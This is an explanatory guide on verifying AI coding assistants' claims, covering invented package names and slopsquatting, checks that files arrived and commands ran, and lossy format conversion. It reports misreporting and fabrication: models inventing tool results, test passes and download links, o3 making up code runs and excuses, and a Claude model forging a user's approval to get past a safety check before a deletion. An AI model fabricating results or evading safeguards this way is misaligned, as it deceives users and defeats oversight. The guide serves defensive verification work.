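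For the invented package in the example session, `npm view dotenv-vault-lite` requests the record from npm and should return a "not found" error. That error is enough to reject the import, so the later steps are unnecessary.

Reading the code would not have revealed that the package was invented. When Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 for this package, the model gave an install command, a `config` function with the options `path`, `encoding` and `debug`, a TypeScript version and a tip about keeping secrets out of version control. The options look right because they belong to `dotenv`, a real and widely used package for the same job. Replacing the invented name with `dotenv` would probably make the script work, but the replacement has to go through the same checks.

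A lookup can also raise false alarms. A company's internal package is real even though the public registry does not list it. A timeout or server error does not show whether a package exists, so a script that automates the lookup should treat only an explicit "not found" as an absence. Churilov required two independent sources to agree that a package was absent, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, which is more than a single session needs. Using the live registry is still worthwhile for anyone. Of 2,464 names that the old lists had marked as missing and that still looked like plausible inventions, 161 belonged to packages that had existed before the models named them.

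### When the name is in the registry

Finding a package proves only that somebody registered the name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of model inventions and found a PyPI package for each. A model asked for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files may recommend `tabula`, but the PDF tool is called `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package on PyPI formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

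Such cases may be common. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied coding models that run on a user's own computer, and its classifier flagged 179 of 823 package recommendations as inventions. About half were missing from PyPI, and the rest were listed there but had suspicious records. The split is only a rough guide, because some of the flagged names are the module names of real packages. The suspicious group includes `skimage`, and the missing group includes `pkg-resources`, which closely matches a module long distributed with `setuptools`.

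The more serious possibility is slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package under a name that a model has invented. Spracklen and colleagues reject comparing a model's output with the registry's list as a way to protect users, since the attacker's package would be on that list. They consider a list of known good packages more effective, but it needs constant updating.

Churilov measured how often people register invented names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them in April 2026, 25 (roughly 1%) had a package about six months later. One of these packages contained malware, and npm later removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that period. This made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to detect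 a difference unless it was large.

At a rate of 1%, any one invented name is unlikely to be dangerous, but models invent a great many. The five models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware. The npm registry has replaced thirteen of these packages with harmless placeholders, so a simple lookup still finds their names.

The most useful part of the package's record for separating these cases is the creation date, because a model cannot have learned about a package that is newer than the code it wrote. For example, someone who looks up `dotenv-vault-lite` next year may find it, because Dasu and colleagues published the name in September 2026 and anybody could have registered it since. If the package is newer than the script that loads it, the model still invented the name, and the package is suspect.

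A package's age is less useful for confirming that it is the right one. `tabula` would pass any age check, and only from its description can you tell that it does a different job. Checking the publisher and source repository helps, because an established package normally has a history of changes, reported bugs and other projects that depend on it. However, the publisher supplies the repository link, so it is worth checking that the repository also mentions the package.

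A good reputation does not guarantee safe code either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reported that a North Korean group had put malware into trusted packages that millions of developers use. Such a package passes every check on its age, publisher and repository. The link between a package and its publisher can also fail. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw that exposed more than 1,500 packages. The flaw was in the system that lets projects publish to npm directly from their own repositories.

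### Invented addresses and names in documentation

Agents also fetch code repositories and skills, which are sets of instructions that extend what an agent can do. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to copy a repository or install a skill. Models invented the location in up to 85% of repository requests and up to 100% of skill requests, depending on the model and the item. Attackers can claim these locations just as they claim package names, and their content then reaches an agent that may be able to run commands. Copying the full address from the project's own website removes the need for the model to supply it.

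False names also spread through text that agents read. Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that one invented package, `react-codeshift`, reached 237 repositories through skills that models had written. Many company websites now publish a file called `llms.txt`, which describes the site for AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers examined 6,214 domains in 2026 and found 120 whose files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Models may have invented some of these names, and others were probably copying errors or abandoned projects.

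The researchers registered some of the names with packages that did nothing except report when someone installed them. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In these cases the model may have copied the name accurately from an official page, so even a name from an official source needs to be looked up.

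### Installing in isolation

A package that passes the first three steps can still be malicious, and installing it may run its code immediately. It should therefore first be installed in an environment without passwords, access keys or private files, such as a virtual machine or a container. A Python virtual environment does not provide this protection. It keeps one project's packages separate from another's, but code in it can still read everything the user can.

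Blocking package scripts during installation, as some developers do, would not have stopped a campaign described in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026). Attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind that models invent. The packages had no install script and infected the computer when a program imported them. The isolation therefore has to last through the first run of the code and its tests. An uneventful installation is weak evidence that a package is safe and no evidence that it works as the model's output describes.

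### Functions and parameters

Once the package is installed, the names left to check are those of its functions and their parameters. Models invent these for real packages too. Dasu and colleagues found an invented `sign` method in code for `jose`, a real JavaScript package, and MiniMax-M3 invented methods of Java's standard library when answering one of the solvable requests. In Python, `help()` prints an installed function's description, including the parameters it accepts. Many JavaScript packages include a type declaration file with the same information.

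Some missing functions existed in earlier versions of a library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give `tf.Session()` and `from sklearn.externals import joblib` as examples of imaginary features. Both once worked, the first in version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow and the second in older releases of scikit-learn. A model that writes them has probably reproduced old code accurately. The program fails as it would with an invented function, but the fix may be to install an older version of the library or find the feature's new name.

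Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can replace some of the slow work of checking every call by hand. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, which compare each call with a description of the library. They also built a tool that derives permitted calls from the library's documentation. The code came from six models, including Claude 3 and GPT-4, which were given three collections of tasks that require libraries. All six are well behind current models, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

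Pyright did best overall, but its results depended heavily on the task. It flagged 85% of the programs by Claude 3 that failed on an invented feature in DS-1000, a collection of data-science problems. In BigCodeBench, which covers many more libraries, it flagged 24%. Across all the models and collections, it flagged between 14% and 85%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which read the code and predicted whether it would run, found between 8% and 29% of the invented features in code by the three larger models.

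Even the better figures are too generous, because a tool can flag a faulty program for an unrelated reason. Miranda-Pena and colleagues therefore examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each collection:

| Task collection | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

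The last column is their judgement of what a much better static tool could catch. Some mistakes are beyond any such tool because they depend on the data. For example, a program may fail only because a table column mixes numbers and text, which the code alone does not show. In other cases the library's type description is too vague. NumPy's function for random choices accepts a simple list but not a list of pairs, and its type description doesn't record the difference, so neither tool flagged a call that was bound to fail.

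In Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the failures came from tasks that left the expected input or output unclear, so these failures were hardly the model's fault.

The tools also raise false alarms. Only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged in BigCodeBench failed when run. A warning about a missing function is worth looking up, but it should not lead to an automatic rewrite. The tools' reports also didn't make automatic repairs much better. When o3-mini tried to fix GPT-4's faulty DS-1000 programs, the share of all GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1% with Pyright's report and to 85.3% without any tool.

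Miranda-Pena and colleagues also used their list of permitted calls to block invented ones while three small models wrote code. In Odex, this reduced invented calls for all three models, in one case from 6% to 4.4% of programs, but fewer programs ran. Results in the other two collections were mixed. Blocking a false parameter does not supply the right one, and in one example a model produced valid parameters that did not do what the user asked for.

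Running the program catches some of what static analysis misses, but only on the lines that run. If the code that handles a rare error calls a nonexistent function, the mistake can go unnoticed until that error occurs. The tests need to reach such lines, or someone has to check those calls against the installed library by hand.

Some inventions pass all five steps because every name in the code is real. Dasu and colleagues found that 43% of the invented answers would compile and run, with the falsehood only in a name, a comment or the explanation. One of their requests relied on processors with Intel's x86-64 design writing 64 bytes to memory in one indivisible step, which the design does not guarantee. The gpt-oss 120B model wrote a data structure that depended on this and invented a quotation from Intel's manual to support it. Registry lookups and type checks would not flag that code, and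 a test might pass thousands of times before two parts of the program interfered with each other. Only a search of the manual would show that the quotation was invented.

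## Checking that a file was received and a command was run

Intel publishes its manual, so anyone can search it for the invented quotation. But no public source records what one user's `settings.md` contains, or what happened when a model tried to run that user's tests, so the evidence for these is in the context and the transcript.

### Confirming that a file arrived

Three steps are usually enough for an input:

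1. Confirm that the file's text is in the context.
2. Ask for a detail that only the file contains.
3. Look for a notice that the harness has cut the text short.

The first step matters because a file's name can reach the model without its contents, as happened with `settings.md` in the example session. A chat program may also show the user an icon for an attachment even though its text never reached the model, for instance because the file is a scan in which the software found no text.

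If a model has read a file in a coding session, the transcript should contain a tool call that opened the file and a result with its text. A search that returned only the file's name does not count, nor does an attempt that returned an error. A claim that the model reviewed every file requires such a result for each one. In a chat program that hides its tool calls, the user can paste the text into the message to ensure that the model receives it. In a long session, compaction may have replaced the file's text with a sentence about it, so the transcript may only prove that the full text was available to the model earlier.

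The detail used in the second step has to be hard to guess. The port in `settings.md` is a poor choice because the PostgreSQL database listens on port 5432 by default, so a model that never saw the file would often be right. The exact wording of an odd comment is better. A user who wants to be nearly certain can add a random six-digit number to the file before the session, which a model without the file would have one chance in a million of guessing. The user then has to compare the answer with their own copy, however sure the model sounds.

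Even a correct answer can mislead if the file is public, because the model may remember it from training. In the astropy session, Gemini correctly named a class and a method from a part of the file it had not received. An agent with disk access may also open the file only after being asked about it, so it can answer correctly even if its earlier work was based on a guess. The transcript shows whether the agent read the file before or after doing that work.

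For the third step, a harness that shortens a long file usually puts a notice at the cut, though Gemini received one and carried on anyway. The harness may keep only the beginning and the end, so it is better to take the detail for the second step from the middle. Some tools cut text without any notice, which can be caught by comparing the line counts of the file and the tool result.

### Questions about a missing image

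Developers measure how models handle missing inputs by leaving something out on purpose. OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's o3 model still answered 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 answered 9% of the time, according to the results that accompanied the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The questions probably encourage invention. For example, a question about the highest curve in the left-hand panel implies that there is a panel. OpenAI's version counts a confident answer as a failure, unlike ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

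A model with a low rate on this test can still be unsafe in some uses. Suppose a program sends the model a photograph of a meter and accepts only a whole number in reply. If the photograph never arrives, the model has no permitted way to report that, and the program stores whatever number comes back. The instructions should therefore allow a reply that means "no image".

Published figures need checking too, including those on the slide that showed these results at GPT-5's launch. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* pointed out a problem with another comparison on the slide, of "coding deception", which listed rates of 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3 but showed o3's bar about three times as high. If the bars were right, GPT-5's rate was nearer 16%.

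### Missing tools and missing attachments

For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a broader test, with requests closer to those in a coding session. It used two sets of 500 prompts. One set contained requests to run code, read a file, run a shell command or query a database, but the model had no tool for the job. An honest model should decline and explain that it lacks the tool.

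The other set consisted of incomplete prompts. Some mentioned an attachment that was absent, some contained an unfilled template placeholder, such as a blank for a customer's name, and some referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. An honest model should respond to these prompts by pointing out what is missing or asking for it.

The card shows the results only as a chart, but *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives percentages. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts and 93.8% of the missing-context prompts. On missing tools, the rate was 61.8% for Haiku 4.5, 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. The best earlier result on missing context was 80.8%, by Sonnet 4.6.

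These percentages must count responses without an invention, although the caption in the original card says the chart shows the "hallucination rate". Taken literally, the caption would mean that Mythos Preview invented something in 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts and Opus 4.6 in only 26.0%. That would contradict Anthropic's statements that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings and that Opus 4.6's rate was elevated.

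A nearby chart in the same card has the same problem. Its caption reads "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest value, 80.0%, although Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to push back on false premises. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out the mismatch. Its author had uploaded the card to Opus 4.6 and asked whether any of the plots had issues, and the model flagged this one first.

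Mythos Preview still made something up in about 15% of the missing-tool prompts and 6% of the missing-context prompts. The 74% for Opus 4.6 on missing tools overstates how often that model hallucinates, because Anthropic had selected prompts on which it tended to do so. The selection may also have raised the rate for Opus 4.5, if the two models share weaknesses. These figures don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary work, where the tools are normally connected and the attachments normally arrive.

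Anthropic's researchers also read the transcripts and found that earlier models had often written out a tool call followed by a result, as if a shell or database had returned it. Mythos Preview instead wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run. The older behaviour is more dangerous for someone reading quickly, because an invented result in the right layout looks real.

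### What the newer Claude cards measure

Anthropic has released newer models since Mythos Preview, and its later cards report input hallucination using different measures. In June 2026, Anthropic still listed a separate missing-context test for Mythos 5. It also said that Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less in general than Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic relied on its automated audit, in which one model sets up a scenario and plays the user while another scores the result.

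The improvement in Mythos 5.1's input hallucination mentioned earlier comes from this audit. The model's score can't be compared with the April percentages, because the audit's definition also covers misrepresenting a file, a tool result or a user's message that the model did receive. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. It also lists long sessions as a limitation, because the audit simulates compaction but covers long runs less thoroughly. A file is most likely to have dropped out of the context in those sessions.

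The same card shows that models can also invent messages from the user. During use inside Anthropic, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, got past the check by inventing a quotation in which the user approved the deletion.

In another session, the model's job was to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this second kind in fewer than 0.001% of completions. When a model cites an instruction or permission that the user does not remember giving, the user can search their own messages for the quoted words in a few seconds.

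### Confirming that a command ran

Events also need three steps:

1. Find the tool call in the transcript.
2. Match its result to what the model says.
3. Repeat the command, or read the file afresh.

To confirm that a command was run, a reader has to find the call in the harness's record, not just in the model's message. A command in a code block looks the same whether the model ran it or only wrote it, and the older Claude models could also invent a matching result. Transcripts normally label each entry as coming from the user, the model or a tool. Many also give each call an identifier that is repeated in its result, so a reader can trace a real result to the call that produced it.

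The check should also cover whether the tool call was the one the work required. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a system card from March 2026, includes a test for a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the name, a model can make a genuine tool call that does not do what the answer needed, which someone who only counts tool calls would miss.

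In the second step, the result should match the numbers in the model's report and be newer than the last change to the code. If the model reports that all 12 tests pass, the result should show 12 passes, not nine passes and three skipped tests. If the model runs the tests at step 20, edits the script at step 25 and reports success at step 30, the test run is real but doesn't cover the code that the user receives.

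Repeating the command catches mistakes that don't show in the transcript, such as a result that depended on a temporary file. The user should run it from their own terminal, on the same version of the code. A different outcome does not prove that the model invented the first one, because some tests depend on the time of day or on a network connection. A few runs will usually show whether the test is unstable.

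Repeating a command that sends an email, charges a card or deletes records may do real damage, so it is safer to check the outbox, the payment record or the database. A user can check a file by opening it from the disk. If the user asks the model to show the file instead, the model may reproduce the intended contents from its context. When an agent rereads the file, a new tool call has to appear in the transcript.

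Capable models still make claims that fail these checks. Anthropic lists examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers, including a case in which the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded from a test it had not run that it had found a security issue.

Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks the models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Rates for models more recent than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

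These rates are far below the 15% to 74% in the missing-tool test, mostly because every prompt in that test contained a gap that the model could fill with an invention. The training episodes were a mixture of tasks, and in most of them the model presumably had the tools it needed. Neither figure gives the rate for a particular user's sessions, which depends heavily on how often a tool fails or a file doesn't arrive.

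### When the harness cancels some of the calls

In bug reports and blog posts from late May and June 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, described sessions in which a tool call appeared in the transcript but had no real result. These accounts indicate what can happen but not how often.

Claude Code can run several tool calls from one turn in parallel. According to users, when one call failed, the harness cancelled the others, which returned nothing or a short cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote the output it expected instead of reporting that the commands had not run.

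The example session could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose the model requests the npm record for `dotenv-vault-lite`, the text of `settings.md` and a test run all at once. The package does not exist, so the npm command returns an error and the harness cancels the other two calls. The context now contains a request for a test run but no result. Because a list of passing tests normally follows such a request, the model is likely to write "12 passed". The user then sees a plausible account of three actions, although only the registry lookup took place.

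An ordinary command failure can trigger this. `grep`, a common search program, returns an error status when it finds no match, and a test run returns one even if only one test fails. Some harnesses account for these cases, but a user can't assume that theirs does.

One user reported that Opus 4.8 had invented both a tool's output and an instruction from the user. Another described a flight search in which the model quoted a price of $891 per person before the tool had returned anything. If that account is right, the cancelled calls do not fully explain the invented outputs, because the flight search had not been cancelled, only left unfinished when the model answered.

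An earlier bug report suggests that cancelled calls do not have to lead to invention. It described the same problem with Opus 4.5, but that model read the files again and retried each call. The user complained about the extra time and cost, not about false results. A single report is weak evidence of how the two models compare. Still, invention depends on both the harness, which causes the missing results, and the model's response to them, so a fix to either could prevent it.

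A different fault in Opus 4.8 prevented tool calls from running. A user who ran long sessions in Japanese found that the marker that opens a tool call had turned into an ordinary word such as "count". The harness did not recognise the call, so the call's contents appeared in the chat as plain text and there was no tool result. The model carried on as if the call had succeeded, but checking for a tool result would have shown that it had not. The model also repeated the broken form in later turns because the earlier attempts were still in its context. The session did not recover without help.

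This user listed a similar bug in Opus 4.7 as fixed and the one in Opus 4.8 as still open. Anthropic published an explanation of the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning, but it does not appear to have published one for the invented results. It has since released Opus 5 and later models, so the reports may not describe current behaviour.

In any harness that runs calls in parallel, when one call in a group fails, the user should read the results of the others before trusting the model's account of them. An empty result doesn't show whether a command worked, since commands that copy or move a file normally print nothing when they succeed. The user can find out by looking for the file on the disk.

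### Why the model's own answer is weak evidence

Asking the model whether it ran the tests adds little to reading the transcript, because the model generates its reply from the context and has no other memory of the session. If the test result is in the context, the model can quote it, but the user can also read it there. If the result is missing, the model has only its own earlier claim to go on. After a sentence such as "I ran the tests", it is likely to answer "yes" and add supporting detail, even if it never ran them.

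The best-known record of this comes from April 2025, when Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tools for running code. Transluce's staff and automated agents produced more than 1,000 conversations with the model. 71 transcripts contain claims by o3 that it had run code on its own laptop and copied the results into its answer, including one that mentions a 2021 MacBook Pro.

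In another conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave one and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pressed for details, it produced the program's supposed output, including running times. But the number was divisible by 3. The model then attributed the error to a typo and claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard problem. When the user asked for the original, it replied that it had already closed the program and the number was gone.

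Each excuse was consistent with the previous one and removed another piece of evidence that the user might have asked for. More questions only led to more inventions. The user could have checked the number much more simply, without the model's help, by adding up its digits. Their sum is divisible by 3, which means the number is too, so it isn't prime.

Transluce proposed several explanations but did not test them by training models differently. One was that rewarding only correct final answers encourages guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues later argued. Another was that o3 had learned to use a code tool in training and imitated the tool when it was absent. This imitation might help on some problems, if writing out the steps of a program leads the model to the right answer.

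A third explanation was that o3 wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and the system discarded that reasoning between turns. When the user asked how it had found the prime, the model's context contained the number but not the reasoning that had led to it. Any admission in that reasoning that the number was a guess would have been lost too. The model had to reconstruct its method, and the usual way to find a large prime is to run a program. This would explain why the false accounts were so detailed, but not why o3 didn't answer that it could not tell.

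Transluce also found that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, made false claims about code tools, and did so more often than the company's GPT models of the time. These results are old, and the count of 71 is not an estimate for any current model. The discarded reasoning is still a useful warning, because even an honest model can't report on a step that its context no longer contains.

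A model's confidence is also not a reliable sign that it received a file or ran a command. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In interviews about its own circumstances, the model often noted that it could not introspect reliably. Those interviews were not about tool calls, but they give little reason to rely on a model's account of its own past actions.

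The wording of the question can also affect the answer. When evaluating Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked models whether a made-up concept existed, then how people typically applied it. A model failed if it rejected the concept when asked directly but answered the second question as if the concept were real. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview passed 80.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0% and Haiku 4.5 56.7%.

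That test didn't include questions about files or commands, but the same problem exists in a coding session. A user who asks "Why was the third test so slow?" assumes that the test ran, while "Did the tests run?" allows the model to answer "no". The request for a detail from a file is also a leading question, and it works as a check only because the user has the file and can see whether the answer is right.

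A model withdrawing its claim doesn't prove that it invented anything. Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview tracked whether the model disclaimed tool results, so a model may disown output that a tool did return. An apology is also a likely response when the user sounds doubtful, even if the original claim was true.

It is more useful to ask the model where the evidence is. The user can ask which tool call ran the tests and what the last line of its result was, then search the transcript for that line. If the line is missing, the model invented it.

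## Changing format: why invention appears and how to check the result

The PNG in the example session passes the checks for commands and files because the model did make a picture, but it wasn't the diagram the user asked for.

Unlike most other output, a converted file should match the content of something that already exists. For that, the model needs the exact source, a way to write the target format and a way to inspect the result. When one of these is missing, the model can still produce something that looks like a conversion.

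### What each kind of conversion needs

The exact source is the full text of the SVG or document, including every coordinate. If the file is still on the disk, a program can read it there even if compaction has removed its text from the context.

Whether the model needs a program to write the result depends on the target format. An SVG is text, so a model can write it directly, as it does code. A PNG contains compressed pixel data and checksums, which are numbers used to detect damage. To write one directly, a model would have to work out every byte correctly, so in practice it needs a program. A Word document (DOCX) is a zip archive of several files, most of them in XML, a text-based markup language. The model can write the XML, but a program has to pack the archive.

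Many assistants can also call an image generator, but it can't replace a converter because it creates a new picture from a description or another picture. The result is at best a close likeness of the original.

Inspecting the result is easy to overlook. A model that writes SVG code can check only the code, unless the harness renders the drawing and adds the image to the context.

| Conversion | Example | What may be missing | What the model may invent |
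|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | SVG to HTML, JSON to YAML | Usually nothing, if the source is in the context | Changed values, extra elements |
| Text to binary | SVG to PNG, Markdown to Word | A program that writes the format | A file, a download link, or a new picture in place of the old one |
| Picture to code | PNG to SVG, screenshot to HTML | Exact coordinates, layers, fonts, anything hidden | Plausible numbers and structure |
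| Summary to anything | A logo drawn before compaction | The source itself | Every detail that the summary omits |

### Converting text that the model can see

Models do fairly well when they are given the source. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,035 examples in 18 formats. The models had to either write a file that matched a description or convert a file from one format to another. Conversion was generally easier, which is evidence against the idea that changing format is enough to cause problems.

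The exceptions included converting charts from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, to TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents, where every model scored below 50%. The models are now old, and the scoring was lenient. For conversions between text formats, the scoring rules were based on the source's field names, nesting and lists, so a wrong value in the right field could pass.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, checked the content much more closely. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, from Python code to sheet music, and asked for a change and then, in a fresh session, for its reverse. One task was to convert an accounting ledger into another ledger format and back. A perfect model would return the original, so nobody had to write reference answers.

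For each field, a program parsed both versions and scored how well the content had survived. In a recipe, for instance, 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g, but 800 g costs many points. The three best models did as follows:

| Model | Score after one round trip | Score after ten | Runs that lost 10 points or more on the first trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% |
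| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% |

The average loss on a single trip looks small because most trips preserved nearly everything, but a few did serious damage and accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice, because the converted document has the right length and all its parts.

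A changed amount in a ledger is closer to a copying error than an invention, because the correct amount was in the context. The user still receives a false figure that looks like the original, and has to compare the files to find it.

Python was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) lost almost nothing. Models have also improved quickly: GPT-4o, from late 2024, scored 14.7 after ten round trips, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 just 16 months later. Current models probably do better still.

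Giving the models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code did not help, and GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3 with them. Laban and colleagues had left out tasks that a short program could do alone, and the models often wrote the new files directly instead of with code, so this result is not evidence against using a converter.

Similar evidence exists for SVG, although it comes from editing. An edit keeps the format but, like a conversion, requires the model to reproduce everything that should stay the same. In *Vector-Bench*, Gupta and Hebbar (2026) damaged 40 SVG drawings in about five places each and described the faults in ordinary language, for example as a signal light that had gone dark. The models had to repair those faults and leave about 60 other objects unchanged.

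Only 32 of 1,360 attempts by 34 models succeeded completely. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 15%. The test's token limit probably lowered these scores, since it capped each answer at between 4,096 and 7,002 tokens, and 40% of Sonnet 5's answers reached the cap. The valid SVG outputs are a fairer measure of accidental changes. In those, the models altered 2.4% of the protected objects, or between one and two per drawing.

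*VectorGym* (2026) seems to contradict this, with SVG editing scores of about 88 for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its measures include how closely the finished picture resembles the intended one, so a drawing with one misplaced object can score very well there and still fail Vector-Bench. Resemblance is an adequate measure for anyone who only needs a nice picture, but not for a circuit diagram, because one misplaced connection makes the diagram wrong.

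### Turning a picture into code

An image shows what a drawing looks like but not how it was built. Two overlapping shapes may look like one, and a word may be editable text or a set of outlines. A model that turns an image into code has to supply these details itself, along with every coordinate.

In *VCode*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much is lost when models redraw pictures as SVGs. They used 464 pictures, each with a question from an existing test. Another model then tried to answer each question from the redrawn picture. It scored 61.7 with the original pictures, 46.8 with GPT-5's versions and 43.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

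All of GPT-5's files rendered, so broken code does not explain the drop. The true loss may be greater than 15 points, because some of the questions were multiple choice and a lucky guess earns points. However, many of the pictures were photographs, which should be much harder to redraw than a flat logo.

Lin and colleagues blame three difficulties. A faithful SVG of a photograph takes thousands of tokens, the model can't see the result while it writes, and language models are poor at turning an irregular outline, such as a dog's, into exact numbers. To compensate, they rendered each attempt, had the model list the differences from the original, and asked for a revision. They also gave the model positions and outlines from separate image-analysis programs. Together these measures raised the score by 12.3 points over Claude Opus 4 alone.

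Another way is to have a program do the tracing. *Creating SVGs with AI*, a blog post by furstenheim, recommends having the model produce a PNG and then running a vectoriser, which traces the edges in the image and writes them out as SVG shapes. A vectoriser works only from the pixels, so it won't add a missing ear to a fox just because foxes usually have two. But it only approximates the original, and it may turn lettering into shapes that can't be edited as text. Furstenheim tried three vectorisers on one image and found enormous differences in quality.

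Models sometimes act as if they have been given an image when none is attached. In *Gemini's Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, Ludditus asked Gemini to redraw an attached image with a fat cat afraid of a mouse, but attached nothing. Gemini returned a drawing of a frightened cat and a tiny mouse. The post also includes other users' examples. In one, ChatGPT said it could see the image clearly and described a grey tabby on a purple blanket with star patterns. People shared these anecdotes because they were funny, so they don't indicate how often this happens. They show that a request to redraw something can contain enough detail for a model to proceed without a source.

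### When no program writes the file

Surge AI asked 1,000 people for conversations in which ChatGPT had failed them, and tried some of the same tasks on other models. One conversation came from Josephina, a teacher who wanted the text of section 4 of a PDF, without footnotes, in a form she could reuse.

She twice forgot to attach the PDF when using Gemini. The first time, Gemini analysed an academic paper it had found online, and the second time, it used an unrelated document from her Google Drive. After she uploaded the right file, Gemini eventually extracted the section, although some paragraph breaks were wrong. She then asked for a Word document, and Gemini gave her a link.

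The link led to a Google search for a storage address ending in a sensible file name for the section. Josephina removed the search part and opened the address directly, but there was no file. When she later asked Gemini to create a Word document, the reply was that it could not.

This looks like an invented file, and Gemini's later answer fits that explanation. That answer isn't proof, because models are unreliable about their own abilities, and Josephina wondered whether the storage had failed. A transcript with tool calls would show whether any program had written a Word file. A user without one can at least open the link before closing the conversation.

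ChatGPT did have a suitable program, and it ran code on the PDF to produce a Word document. The document opened, but the text began mid-sentence with a stray "47" and had spaces in the middle of words. Josephina noticed the errors only when she opened it, and seven more rounds of corrections failed to fix them. Having a converter therefore prevents the model from inventing a file, but the file it produces can still be faulty.

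Gemini's link also fits the missing-tool tests described earlier, in which models often wrote out the result of a tool they did not have. A download link is easy to imitate because it follows a pattern and the user already knows roughly what the file name should be.

### What a summary leaves out

A missing source is harder to notice than a missing file, because the model can still produce a result that looks complete.

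A company's logo is an SVG made of three paths, the outlines that define its shapes. The paths contain 120 coordinates in total, each a whole number from 0 to 99. If all 100 values are equally likely, each coordinate carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of information, so all 120 carry about 800 bits. The model drew the logo earlier in the session, and the harness has since compacted the context, leaving only a twelve-word description of the logo: "Fox-head logo, facing left: navy outline, orange face, white cheek, three paths."

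If each of those words were a free choice from a vocabulary of 10,000, the summary would carry 12 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 160 bits. Ordinary English carries much less. There are 100¹²⁰ = 10²⁴⁰ possible sets of coordinates but at most 10⁴⁸ such summaries, so the average summary must represent at least 10¹⁹² different logos. The model has no information in its context to identify the right one.

The gap remains even if the result can be less exact. If each coordinate only has to be within two units of the original, it still has about 20 distinguishable values, and specifying the whole set takes about 520 bits.

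The calculation assumes that the coordinates follow no pattern. Twelve words could describe three concentric circles exactly, and a model may remember a world-famous logo from its training data, but neither applies to a small company's fox logo.

*KVMem* (2026) makes the general point that if two different histories lead to the same summary, no later step that has only the summary can answer a question about how they differ. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) study how long a summary must be to answer a set of later questions within a given error rate. They prove that the minimum length equals a quantity computer scientists had already studied, the number of bits one person must send to another who will then have to answer a question the sender could not foresee.

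They also tested a working system, Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context, told the service that it would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list, and had it write a summary. Then they asked about 100 addresses from the list and 100 that were not on it, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

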